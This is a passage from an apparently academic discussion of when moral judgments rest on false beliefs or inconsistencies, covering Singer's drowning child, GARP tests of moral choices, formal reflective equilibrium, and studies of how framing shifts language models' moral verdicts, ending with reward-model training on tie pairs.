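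The people in Royzman, Kim and Leeman's 2015 study who doubted that the pair would come to no harm had a reason to condemn them, and the story had only ruled that reason out by stipulation. When the researchers counted people as dumbfounded only if they accepted that there was no harm and had no other principle against the act, hardly anyone qualified. (Doubts about whether a man's body would really stop a trolley raise the same difficulty.)

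These participants were judging what usually happens between siblings, and they may well have been right about that. So although no harm occurred in the story, they may not have held a false belief. Their verdict could be accurate for real cases and wrong only for this very unusual pair. If Railton is right that the pair took a reckless risk, the verdict may be accurate even for them.

Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied in 2020 that people who endorse a principle about harm when asked about it often don't mention it unprompted or apply it consistently to other cases. They may have adopted it only after condemning the siblings. Liu and Ditto's results make this more plausible, because people who think an act is wrong in itself also tend to expect it to do harm. To find out whether the condemnation or the concern about harm came first, researchers would need to change what people believe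 about the risk, and telling them that everything turned out well evidently does little to change this.

### Whether full information would make people right

Some philosophers have used corrected beliefs to define what is good or right. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a rational desire is one that would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In his example, a traveller craves milk because he feels unwell, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. If he knew, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. Ideal observer theories, such as Roderick Firth's, apply a similar idea to morality. Under these theories, roughly, an act is wrong if an informed and impartial observer would disapprove of it.

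The traveller's case is convincing because the new fact gives him a reason to choose a different drink. But facts can also change people's minds without giving them a reason. An accurate film of an execution would probably make viewers more opposed to the death penalty, and an accurate film of the murder that led to it would probably make them less opposed, even if they already knew everything the films showed. Brandt wanted people to picture the facts vividly, but he needs some way to decide how vivid each film should be and in which order to show them.

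In surveys in six countries, published in 2023, Alberto Alesina, Armando Miano and Stefanie Stantcheva found that making people think about immigrants before asking them about redistribution lowered their support for it. Giving people accurate figures about immigrants didn't help, and seemed mainly to remind them of the subject. A story about one hard-working immigrant did slightly better than the figures, though it told people much less about immigrants as a whole.

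David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could be fully informed about every life they might lead. For example, part of what it is like to live in an isolated religious community may be not knowing what life is like elsewhere, so someone who had experienced all the alternatives could no longer appreciate that life from the inside. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that someone who had absorbed so much information might have a very different character, and it is unclear why an ordinary person should defer to her. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) raise a related worry about machines that try to learn what people want. People often form a preference while answering a question about it, so a machine that informs and questions someone may partly create the answer it records.

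These objections are much weaker against correcting a single belief. The voter doesn't have to become another person to learn that the evidence for deterrence is poor. But the objections do count against treating any change of mind after new information as an improvement, so the critic still has to say why this particular fact should have changed the voter's mind.

### Which facts matter, and in which direction

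To show that a false factual belief undermines a moral judgment, a critic needs a moral premise about whether the fact bears on the judgment and another about which way it counts. Thomas, in *Eighth Amendment Challenges to the Death Penalty*, traces public support for the death penalty to the beliefs that some crimes deserve death and that executions deter. Evidence about murder rates bears on the second belief but not the first, so it gives a reason to reconsider only to supporters who rely on deterrence.

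People who accept the same facts can also disagree about which way those facts should change a moral judgment. Researchers have repeatedly found that American courts are more likely to sentence a murderer to death if the victim was white. Marshall regarded discrimination as a reason to abolish the death penalty. Ernest van den Haag argued that unequal sentencing doesn't make any guilty person's punishment less deserved. Someone who agreed with him might conclude that courts should execute more of the people who murder black victims.

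As with the panel member and survival rates, the critic can often take her moral premise from the person she is criticising. A voter who supports executions because they save lives has already granted it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think most people, including many who deny that there are objective moral facts, accept that nobody should base a moral judgment on ignorance. Correcting ignorance therefore holds people to a standard they already accept. But people can agree that ignorance is bad without knowing which facts they need. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge this and say a theory of ideal observers has to specify which features of an act matter. They would use surveys to find out what people consider relevant. The surveys would give a learner a moral premise that people hold, but not yet a reason to think it is correct.

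### When people dispute the facts themselves

A cook who boils crabs alive sees nothing wrong with it because he believes they feel nothing. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed over 300 studies for the British government and found strong evidence that crabs are sentient, meaning they can have experiences such as pain. The evidence includes how animals respond to anaesthetics and whether they will accept an injury to get something they need. Other scientists doubt such conclusions. The neuroscientist Brian Key has argued that even fish can't feel pain, because their brains lack the structures that produce it in humans.

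A critic can show at most that the cook is too confident that crabs don't feel pain. Suppose the evidence supports a 60 percent chance that they do, and the cook had put it at 1 percent. Correcting him changes his verdict only if he also thinks it is wrong to take a 60 percent chance of causing severe pain for the sake of a meal. That premise is plausible, but it is about how much risk to impose on others, which he didn't need to consider while he felt sure that crabs were unfeeling.

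The cook may also have a motive for his confidence. Brock Bastian and colleagues reported in 2012 that people credited food animals with less of a mind when they expected to eat meat soon. If the cook's belief comes from wanting to keep cooking crabs, he may respond to the evidence by finding another way to defend cooking them.

Part of the disagreement may not be factual. Two people could agree that a crab has a brief unpleasant sensation, which it neither remembers nor thinks about, and still disagree about whether to call this suffering. If the one who says it isn't suffering means that such a sensation doesn't matter morally, further research on crabs won't show that he is wrong.

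## Judgments that conflict with a person's other commitments

A critic who can't settle whether crabs suffer may still find fault with the cook's judgment by examining his other beliefs. Suppose the cook refuses to buy eggs from caged hens. He isn't sure that hens suffer, but he thinks it is wrong to take a serious risk of causing severe pain for the sake of a meal. If he then accepts that boiling a crab alive takes such a risk, but still says that boiling crabs is fine, he contradicts himself. Logic alone shows that at least one of these three claims is false.

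Many judgments conflict with a person's other commitments only under a further assumption. If a cook condemns a rival for boiling lobsters alive but boils crabs alive himself, his judgment conflicts with his own practice only if no difference between the animals matters morally.

Judgments can also conflict because no ranking of the options fits them all. Suppose a member of the kidney panel favours the younger of two patients, unless their ages are within five years of each other, in which case she favours whoever has waited longer. Ruth is 40 and has waited one year, Ben is 44 and has waited two, and Carl is 48 and has waited three. The member picks Ben over Ruth and Carl over Ben because of the waiting times, but Ruth over Carl because Ruth is eight years younger. Each choice sounds reasonable, yet whoever gets the kidney, she thinks somebody else has a better claim. The philosopher Larry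 Temkin has argued that one option may really be better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. Most philosophers disagree, and calling her choices a mistake assumes that they are right.

### The drowning child and the distant famine

In his 1972 article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer makes the best-known charge that people treat like cases differently. In his example, you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to walk on. Singer argues that it is also wrong to spend money on luxuries when the same money could save a child from starving abroad. He supports this with the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.

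Many readers find that principle too demanding but still feel uneasy about treating the two children differently. In 2012, Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar called this kind of thinking consistency reasoning. It starts when someone judges two cases differently although they seem alike in every way that matters. She can then change one of her verdicts or point to a morally relevant difference. If she names a difference, other people can ask whether she would also count it as relevant in other cases. Unlike reflective equilibrium, consistency reasoning compares cases directly, and nobody has to state a principle.

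Distance is an obvious difference between the two children. In research for a Harvard thesis, Jay Musen asked people to imagine that a typhoon had devastated part of a poor country and that they could help by giving money. When they imagined being on holiday there, 68 percent said they had an obligation to help. When they imagined being at home while a friend showed them the same scene by smartphone, only 34 percent said so.

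Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, give a reason to doubt that distance itself caused this gap. Being near a victim usually comes with other differences, such as being better able to help. In one experiment, a thief is about to rob someone in a public square, and one bystander stands beside the victim while another stands on the far side. The nearer bystander is better placed to help if they have to walk over to warn the victim, so the researchers compared that version with one in which distance gave neither bystander an advantage. Across five experiments, they found that distance itself had no effect once they had removed such differences. Musen's two versions may also differ in more than distance, since a holidaymaker is a guest in the country and might feel she owes it something.

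The philosopher Frances Kamm, by contrast, thinks that nearness does explain why we feel a stronger obligation to the child in the pond, and that we are right to feel it. An argument that distance misleads people can therefore fail either because they are responding to something else or because distance does matter morally.

Singer's comparison doesn't depend on Musen's result, because a critic can ask about any other difference that people propose. The most serious one may be that the pond case involves a single rescue, while there will be another starving child tomorrow. This could justify a limit on how much a person has to give over her lifetime, but it wouldn't justify giving nothing, since somebody who passed a drowning child every morning could hardly ignore them all.

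### Why an experiment counts against the pair

Kumar and May prefer an argument about pairs of judgments that combines consistency reasoning with an experiment. The experiment identifies the main difference that leads someone to judge two similar cases differently. If that difference is morally irrelevant, at least one of her judgments is unjustified. To find such a difference, a psychologist can change one feature of a case and see whether people's answers change. If they do, the feature explains why the two judgments differ, though it may explain very little about either judgment by itself.

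The conclusion applies to the two judgments as a pair, not to either one alone. Suppose Musen was right about the effect of distance, and distance is morally irrelevant. Being close to the victims might make people imagine a duty they don't have, or being far away might keep them from noticing one they do have. The gap between 34 and 68 percent would be the same either way.

Kumar and May give the example of Frank, who condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming. If he judges them differently only because he is more familiar with dogs than with farm animals, he should accept both practices or neither. If he also has more independent reason to think dog fighting wrong than to think factory farming permissible, he should reject factory farming too. That reason has to come from his other moral beliefs, because learning that familiarity explains the difference doesn't show which judgment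 is mistaken.

An argument against a pair of judgments can seriously weaken a principle that rests on them, even if nobody knows which judgment to change. For example, philosophers often defend the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect by citing people's opposite verdicts on Footbridge and Switch. If a morally irrelevant difference produced those verdicts, they no longer support the principle.

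### Deciding which judgment to give up

A simple probability calculation shows how someone might choose. Suppose a woman who has just read Singer is 95 percent confident that leaving the child in the pond would be wrong. She is 90 percent confident that there is no morally relevant difference between leaving that child and refusing to send the same sum to save a child abroad, and 80 percent confident that refusing is permissible. She notices that these judgments can't all be true.

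If she had treated the judgments as independent, the probability that all of them are true was

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.684.$$

She now has to rule this combination out. To find her new confidence in a judgment, she subtracts 0.684 from her old confidence and divides by the probability of everything that remains, $1 - 0.684 = 0.316$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{leaving the child in the pond is wrong:} \quad & (0.95 - 0.684)/0.316 \approx 0.84\\
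\text{there is no relevant difference:} \quad & (0.90 - 0.684)/0.316 \approx 0.68\\
\text{refusing to send the money is permissible:} \quad & (0.80 - 0.684)/0.316 \approx 0.37
\end{aligned}$$

She should now think refusing to send the money is probably wrong. But the calculation gives only a 54 percent chance that this is her sole mistake, so she shouldn't consider the question settled.

The answer depends heavily on where she starts:

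| Judgment | Starts at → ends at | Other two confidences swapped | All equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the child in the pond is wrong | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.95 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| There is no relevant difference | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.63 |
| Refusing to send the money is permissible | 0.80 → 0.37 | 0.90 → 0.68 | 0.90 → 0.63 |

Suppose a person judges two cases differently but also believes there is no relevant difference between them. If she is more confident in her judgments about the cases, she should conclude that there is probably a relevant difference, even if she can't yet say what it is. If she is equally confident in all three beliefs, she can tell that at least one is wrong but not which to drop, even if she does the arithmetic perfectly. Her starting levels of confidence are themselves moral input, because they record how much she trusts each of her moral judgments.

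The result also depends on the assumption that her judgments are independent. If she is right about the pond whenever she is right that there is no relevant difference, the chance that all her judgments were true rises to 0.72, and her confidence that she may keep her money falls to about 0.29.

### How people respond to a conflict

People sometimes revise a principle when they see what it implies. In two experiments published in 2015, Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel asked people about a utilitarian principle, which most of them strongly endorsed. The participants then judged a dilemma in which nearly everyone rejects the act that would do the most good. (In a standard example, a surgeon kills one healthy patient and uses the patient's organs to save five others.) Afterwards they were less confident in the principle, and the change lasted for at least several hours.

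This roughly matches the calculation's result for people who are surer of the verdict than of the principle. But they may still have been wrong to give up the principle. A committed utilitarian would say that they gave up a true one because of a vivid story.

In a study of trolley cases, Lombrozo (2009) found that only consequentialists moderated their verdicts when two cases that usually get different answers appeared side by side. This doesn't show that the deontologists were stubborn, because someone who believes it is worse to kill a person as a means than as a side effect already sees a relevant difference between the cases, so seeing them together reveals no inconsistency for her to correct.

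Singer's argument can also change what people do. In 2020 Matthew Lindauer and colleagues, including Singer and Greene, reported that people gave more to charity after reading the pond argument together with an evolutionary explanation of why we favour nearby victims. The increase was not reliably different from the effect of showing people a picture of one needy child. Some of these donors may have followed the argument and others may just have felt guilty, and we can't distinguish them by how much they gave.

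People can also remove a conflict without noticing. In experiments Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon published in 1999, students decided a libel case about a message on an internet bulletin board. Beforehand, the students gave opinions on separate questions, such as whether a bulletin board is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. These opinions were mostly unrelated at first, but once the students had reached a verdict, their opinions shifted to support it. Holyoak and Powell reviewed evidence of this kind in 2016 and proposed that moral judgment works similarly, with principles, factual beliefs and verdicts adjusting to one another until they fit.

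If they are right, some of the fit among a person's judgments may come from a verdict the person reached first. A learner who wants to know how much someone trusts each judgment should therefore ask before that person sees the conflict.

### Whether a ranking could explain someone's choices

The panel member's circle of three patients is easy to spot, but the same kind of conflict can be very hard to see across dozens of choices with changing options. Economists look for it with the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which they developed to test whether a shopper's purchases could all have come from one stable set of preferences.

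Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied GARP to moral judgments. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Participants could sacrifice all, none or, in most scenarios, some of the civilians. They chose what felt morally right in 21 scenarios, which varied in how many soldiers were at risk and how many each civilian death would save.

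Suppose $S$ million soldiers are at risk and each civilian death saves $r$ of them. A person can then spare $c$ million civilians and save $s$ million soldiers as long as

$$r\,c + s \le S.$$

When she chooses one outcome over another that satisfies this condition, she reveals that the chosen outcome seems at least as right to her. If she could have had the other outcome and also saved more people, she reveals that the chosen one seems *more* right. She violates GARP if she reveals, directly or through a chain of choices, that $x$ seems at least as right as $y$, and also reveals directly that $y$ seems more right than $x$.

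For example, suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk and killing 3 million civilians would save them all. A participant spares every civilian, so she must think that sparing 3 million civilians is better than saving 6 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving 5 million. In another scenario, 5 million soldiers are at risk and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. This time she sacrifices all the civilians, so she must think that saving 5 million soldiers is better than sparing 4 million civilians, and therefore better than sparing 3 million. No single ranking of the outcomes allows both choices. The inference assumes that it is better to save more people of the same kind, which Taurek would have denied but hardly anyone else does.

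The table shows the results for the version in which the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, with simulated participants for comparison. A person could commit up to 152 violations.

| Who made the 21 choices | Share with no violations | Median violations |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 0 |
| Participants who chose a compromise at least once | 59% | 0 |
| Simulated: perfectly consistent except for one random slip | 39% | 1 |
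| Simulated: respond to costs as people did on average, otherwise random | about 0% | 45 |
| Simulated: choose at random | about 0% | 61 |

The participants who compromised matter most, because anyone who gives the same extreme answer 21 times automatically passes the consistency test, while people who compromise can be inconsistent in many ways.

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have an unconscious system for weighing moral values. They argue that conscious reasoning couldn't have produced these results, because a participant would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. This inference seems hasty, because someone could satisfy GARP, rounding aside, by deliberately following a simple rule such as always sparing half the civilians. Participants as a whole didn't follow that rule, since they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more soldiers,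 but some individuals may have used simple rules.

The researchers also see their results as evidence against Greene's dual-process theory, because he had suggested that people can't weigh the emotional prohibition on killing against other values. Greene replied that his theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that he missed their main point, that no version of the theory explains compromises that are also consistent. Whoever is right about the mechanism, the experiment is good evidence that people can balance two moral values without contradicting themselves.

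Consistent answers are not evidence that participants balanced soldiers' and civilians' lives correctly. Someone who gave no weight to the lives of one group would still get a perfect score. When the story said that the soldiers had volunteered, or that the civilians had supported the war, 78 percent of participants changed some of their answers. On a scale where 0.5 means caring equally about both groups, the average weight on civilians rose from 0.61 when the soldiers hadn't volunteered and the civilians hadn't supported the war to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. Most people were still consistent within each version. They had a plausible reason to change their ranking, but someone whose ranking changed only because of the wording could also pass the test in each version.

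*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to test the consistency of language models' answers to moral questions, such as whether to use personal data without consent when society would benefit greatly. A model that passes answers as if it had a stable ranking of the options but, as with people, that ranking may still be a bad one.

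### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

GARP can reveal an inconsistency but not how to remove it. Reflective equilibrium is supposed to show how, but philosophers have often described it so loosely that two people could follow it and do quite different things. In 2021 Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun published a formal model of reflective equilibrium precise enough to run on a computer.

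In their model, an agent has a set of commitments (sentences it accepts) and a theory (a set of principles). The agent also knows which sentences follow from which. It scores each combination of commitments and theory by

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F,$$

where $A$ measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, $S$ measures how systematic the theory is (roughly, how much follows from how few principles), and $F$ measures how faithful the commitments are to the ones the agent began with. The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that gives the best score with its current commitments, then the commitments that give the best score with that theory, and so on until it can't improve. It has to stop eventually, because there are only so many combinations and it changes only when the score rises.

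The panel member could use this to compare two ways of removing her conflicts. She could keep all her verdicts and adopt a complicated theory full of exceptions, or she could give up some verdicts and adopt a simple one. Suppose both theories account perfectly for the verdicts she ends up with, and the other scores are as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Option | $A$ | $S$ | $F$ | $Z$ with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | $Z$ with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
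|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every verdict | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.76 | **0.88** |
| Give up some verdicts | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.86** | 0.78 |

A person should give up some verdicts if she cares a lot about having a systematic theory, and keep them all if she cares mainly about staying close to what she first believed. The model doesn't determine which she should care about.

In simulations by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, agents took on new commitments that their theories implied and dropped some of their original ones. That answers critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was too vague to work as a method. A simulation can't show that the final commitments are true. The model also treats commitments as all or nothing, so it treats giving up a passing opinion the same as giving up a deep conviction.

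Andreas Freivogel used the model in 2023 to study whether agents who start with different commitments end up agreeing. Their commitments generally became more similar, but they did not all end up the same. So two careful people could complete the process and still disagree about who should get a kidney, without either having made a mistake that the method could find.

Greene would add psychology to the method, because experiments can reveal hidden tensions among people's existing beliefs about what they ought to do. In the formal model, such a discovery could link sentences that the agent had treated as unrelated. The agent would still need its old commitments and its weights to decide what to change.

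### Consistent and wicked

A person can remove every conflict from his moral beliefs and still have terrible ones. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this objection to reflective equilibrium in 2010. They described a man who holds, as one of his considered judgments, that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. He could build a theory around this judgment and revise his other beliefs to fit it, but it would be strange to call the resulting view reasonable.

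Arguments from inconsistency don't help with a man who has no conflicts left among his commitments, but real people are seldom so consistent. Defenders of slavery usually relied on false claims about the people they enslaved, and would have been outraged to receive the same treatment. Arguments from inconsistency could therefore make progress against them, which is a good reason to use such arguments.

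A better reply is that agreement among judgments counts as support only if the judgments were somewhat reliable to begin with. Suppose two of a person's moral judgments bear on the same yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the question is otherwise open, the chance that they are right when they agree is

$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69.$$

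If two judgments are each right only half the time, their agreement leaves the chance that they are right at 50 percent. If each is right 40 percent of the time, agreement lowers that chance to about 31 percent. The judgments of the man who believes in random killing are presumably right less than half the time. A defender of reflective equilibrium can say so, but only by relying on a moral judgment about which starting points are bad.

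### When the conflict is only apparent

People can hold conflicting moral judgments without being mistaken. A doctor who has promised to attend her daughter's wedding and is then needed for an emergency operation may think that she ought to attend and that she ought to operate. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that someone in her position needn't have a false belief. The two judgments contradict each other only if we also assume that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both together, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Williams rejected the first assumption. His view would explain why the doctor may owe her daughter an apology even if she was right to operate.

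Given Williams's point, her belief that she has two real obligations need not be a mistake. But she has made a mistake if she thinks both that operating is better overall and that attending is better overall. The war experiment supports this distinction, because most participants gave weight to both soldiers and civilians and still chose consistently. Having several values can make a choice difficult, but it doesn't by itself excuse choices that no ranking could produce.

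Common morality may be inconsistent, just as one person's beliefs can be. Brand Ballard (2003) considers this possibility in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*. He suggests that anyone who applied reflective equilibrium properly might then have to be more open to revising common morality than biomedical ethicists of either main school have admitted. If common morality is inconsistent, a learner who had faithfully absorbed ordinary moral opinion would have absorbed its conflicts too, and couldn't remove them by collecting more opinions.

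People accused of inconsistency most often reply that the critic has overlooked a difference between the cases. They are often right, as when someone accepts affirmative action for one group but not another because of the groups' histories. But no two cases are exactly alike, so a person determined to keep both verdicts can always find a difference. Holyoak and Simon's study of students suggests that she may sincerely believe this difference mattered all along.

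Her critic can test the difference she cites by putting it in another case. Suppose she says she may ignore the starving child because he is far away. The critic asks her to imagine a child in a flooding room a thousand miles away, whom she could free by using her phone to pay the price of a suit. If she thinks she would have to pay, then distance doesn't excuse her from helping the starving child. If she sincerely thinks she could put the phone away and let the child drown, her verdicts are consistent, and the critic needs an argument that distance doesn't matter.

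## Training models to ignore irrelevant features of moral labels

A critic can ask someone about the flooding room, but a researcher can question a language model thousands of times, changing one feature of a case each time. If every question starts a new conversation, the model can't match its answer to an earlier one. Many of these models learned partly from people's labels, so whatever influenced those people may also influence the models' verdicts.

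### How much models' verdicts change

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories before moral choices, separated by the word "Later". The stories described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In 687 of the choices, one option was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. After an unpleasant story, Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the option that followed the moral rule was on average over 30 percentage points lower than with no story.

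Most of that drop probably wasn't caused by the stories' unpleasantness. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered this model's probability, and unpleasant stories didn't lower it by much more than 10 points compared with neutral ones in any of the four models. Three of the four models were small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no reliable change when it judged other people's behaviour. Qwen3-4B did show a reliable change, and was over 15 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one.

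Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect of those circumstances, and in two models the effect grew. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect without removing it. In one case, Qwen3-4B reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood after dealing with an untidy roommate, and that this might affect the user's decision. This reasoning is sensible for predicting the user's decision but poor for judging what the user should do.

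Larger models' moral verdicts also depend on how people tell a story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had one model rewrite each dilemma in 11 ways and asked four others who was at fault. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 percent that changed when the models were given the same text again. Retelling the dilemma from a neutral point of view altered 24.3 percent.

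One of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's two retellings stayed in the first person and mainly dropped the forum's own language, though they describe both as changes of viewpoint. It changed 21.3 percent of verdicts, while the third-person retelling changed 27.3 percent. So the forum's language may explain most of the effect, and the narrator's viewpoint only a small part. Moving the same instructions for giving a verdict from the user's message to the system message, where developers usually put them, had a similar effect, changing 22.5 percent of verdicts on average and 39 percent of GPT-4.1's.

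Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Framing Matters* that reframing a case without changing its facts reversed 28.6 percent of decisions on average, but plain paraphrases reversed about 18 percent. The table shows their results for moral dilemmas, with the figure for paraphrases in brackets.

| Change to the dilemma | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story told in a way that appeals to certain values | 38.0% (14.3%) | 33.4% (12.4%) | 42.6% (13.1%) |
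| One option's results described as immediate, the other's as long-term | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
| One option described more vividly | 12.9% (12.7%) | 9.6% (8.8%) | 12.5% (9.2%) |

Only the appeal to values clearly beat paraphrasing in all three models, but it may also change the facts being judged. In one of the researchers' examples, a post with harmful ideology is described as either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate". Someone who read only the second description wouldn't know that the post was harmful, and could reasonably reach a different verdict.

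In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave the same 22 dilemmas to several language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models favoured doing nothing even more than people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not. The models' advice therefore changed depending on whether the question was about acting or refraining. The researchers also compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and that training seemed to cause both biases.

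Changing a verdict can be reasonable when the details of a dilemma change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered 302 dilemmas by spelling out the good results of breaking a rule, describing the victims' suffering, or replacing strangers with the agent's family. Most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 points more likely to break the rule. A group of 132 people shifted in the same direction by 8 to 12 points, but family had the largest effect on them, while good results had the largest effect on most of the models. Sauter and Schirmer call these features morally relevant and say it is an open normative question how sensitive to them a model should be. Counting every change as instability would penalize a model for giving a different verdict when a hostage is the agent's daughter.

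### What it means to ignore a feature

In 2021 Victor Veitch and colleagues gave a precise definition of ignoring a feature of a text, which they called counterfactual invariance. Let $X$ be a text, $Z$ a feature of it, and $X(z)$ the text as it would have been if the feature had taken the value $z$ and everything not caused by the feature had stayed the same. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

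$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z'.$$

If $Z$ is whether a story is in the first or third person, an invariant model gives the same verdict on both versions.

Real collections of text seldom contain both versions of a story. Researchers can write the missing versions, or they can look for a statistical pattern that any invariant model must show in the texts they have. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, credit Veitch and colleagues with showing that the right pattern depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. With $Y$ for the label, and $\perp$ meaning "is statistically independent of", the two conditions are:

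$$\begin{aligned}
\text{text causes label:} \quad & f(X) \perp Z\\
\text{label causes text:} \quad & f(X) \perp Z \mid Y
\end{aligned}$$

The first requires the model's scores to have the same distribution whatever the value of the feature. The second requires this only among texts with the same label.

To see why the difference matters, imagine that annotators read stories and say whether the main character acted wrongly. Half of the stories describe serious wrongs and half describe trivial ones, and half of each kind are in the first person. The annotators condemn every serious wrong. They condemn a trivial one only if the story is in the third person, because they go easier on people who tell their own story. Now take a model that ignores viewpoint and gives every serious wrong a score of 1 and every trivial one a score of 0:

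| Stories | Average score, first person | Average score, third person |
|---|---|---|
| All stories | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stories the annotators condemned | 1 | 0.5 |

This model meets the first condition but not the second. First-person stories were condemned only when they described something serious, so a penalty on differences within each label would discourage correct judgments.

The reverse happens if people decide whether someone acted wrongly, then write a comment to explain their verdict, and a model has to work out the verdict from the comment. Suppose 70 percent of the comments on one forum condemn the person, compared with 40 percent on another. An accurate model should give the first forum's comments higher scores on average, so the first condition would force it to make mistakes. The requirement that a forum's style make no difference should apply only when comparing comments that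 reach the same verdict.

Moral labels are mostly of the first kind, since annotators usually read a case and then judge it. But the first condition also assumes that nobody chose the cases by their labels. A researcher who kept equal numbers of condemned and excused characters could create a link between viewpoint and seriousness.

To enforce the first condition, researchers can add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

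$$\text{prediction error} \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\| \,\mathbb{E}[\phi(f(X)) \mid Z=0] \;-\; \mathbb{E}[\phi(f(X)) \mid Z=1]\, \Big\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ turns each score into a list of numbers, such as the score and its square, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a smaller difference. If $\phi$ returned only the score, the penalty would compare average scores. With a rich enough $\phi$, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Statisticians call the distance inside the bars the maximum mean discrepancy. For the second condition, the researcher computes the penalty separately for each label and adds the results.

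Meeting the condition that applies is necessary for a model to be invariant, but not sufficient. If telling a story in the first person turned some high scores into low ones and as many low scores into high ones, the distributions would match even though many individual verdicts depended on viewpoint. Changes in opposite directions similarly hid most of the inconsistent answers in Andow's trolley experiment.

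### Tie pairs in a two-feature model

Because of this weakness, many researchers prefer to write the missing versions. They often use them to train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score outputs, and whose scores then steer the training of another model. Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

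$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 percent.

Suppose people compare written answers to moral dilemmas, and only two features affect their choices. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer mentions the harm an act did and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be 1 if its tone is warm and 0 if it is cold. The score is $r = w_x x + w_z z$, and the (invented) data are:

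- 100 comparisons of a warm answer that mentions the harm with a cold answer that doesn't, in which people prefer the warm answer 90 times
- 100 comparisons of answers that differ only in tone, in which people prefer the warm answer 65 times

The weights that fit these data best satisfy

$$w_x + w_z = \ln\frac{90}{10} \approx 2.20, \qquad w_z = \ln\frac{65}{35} \approx 0.62,$$

so $w_x$ is about 1.58. Now a researcher decides that tone is irrelevant. She adds $n$ pairs of answers that differ only in tone and labels each pair a tie. Training treats a tie as half a preference in each direction. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, each tie adds

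$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the loss, which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. The best weight on tone becomes

$$w_z = \ln\frac{65 + n/2}{35 + n/2}.$$

| Tie pairs | Weight on warm tone | Weight on mentioning harm | Chance of preferring a cold answer that mentions harm to a warm one that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 1.58 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.30 | 1.89 | 83% |
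| 900 | 0.06 | 2.14 | 89% |

The weight on harm rises because the model still has to fit the first 100 comparisons, and tone now accounts for less of them. Without the second 100 comparisons, even a few tie pairs would bring the weight on tone to zero, because tone would have gained its weight only by appearing alongside the mention of harm. When the annotators themselves favour warm answers, it takes many more tie pairs to reduce the weight, and no number of them brings it to zero.

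### Three ways to train a reward model

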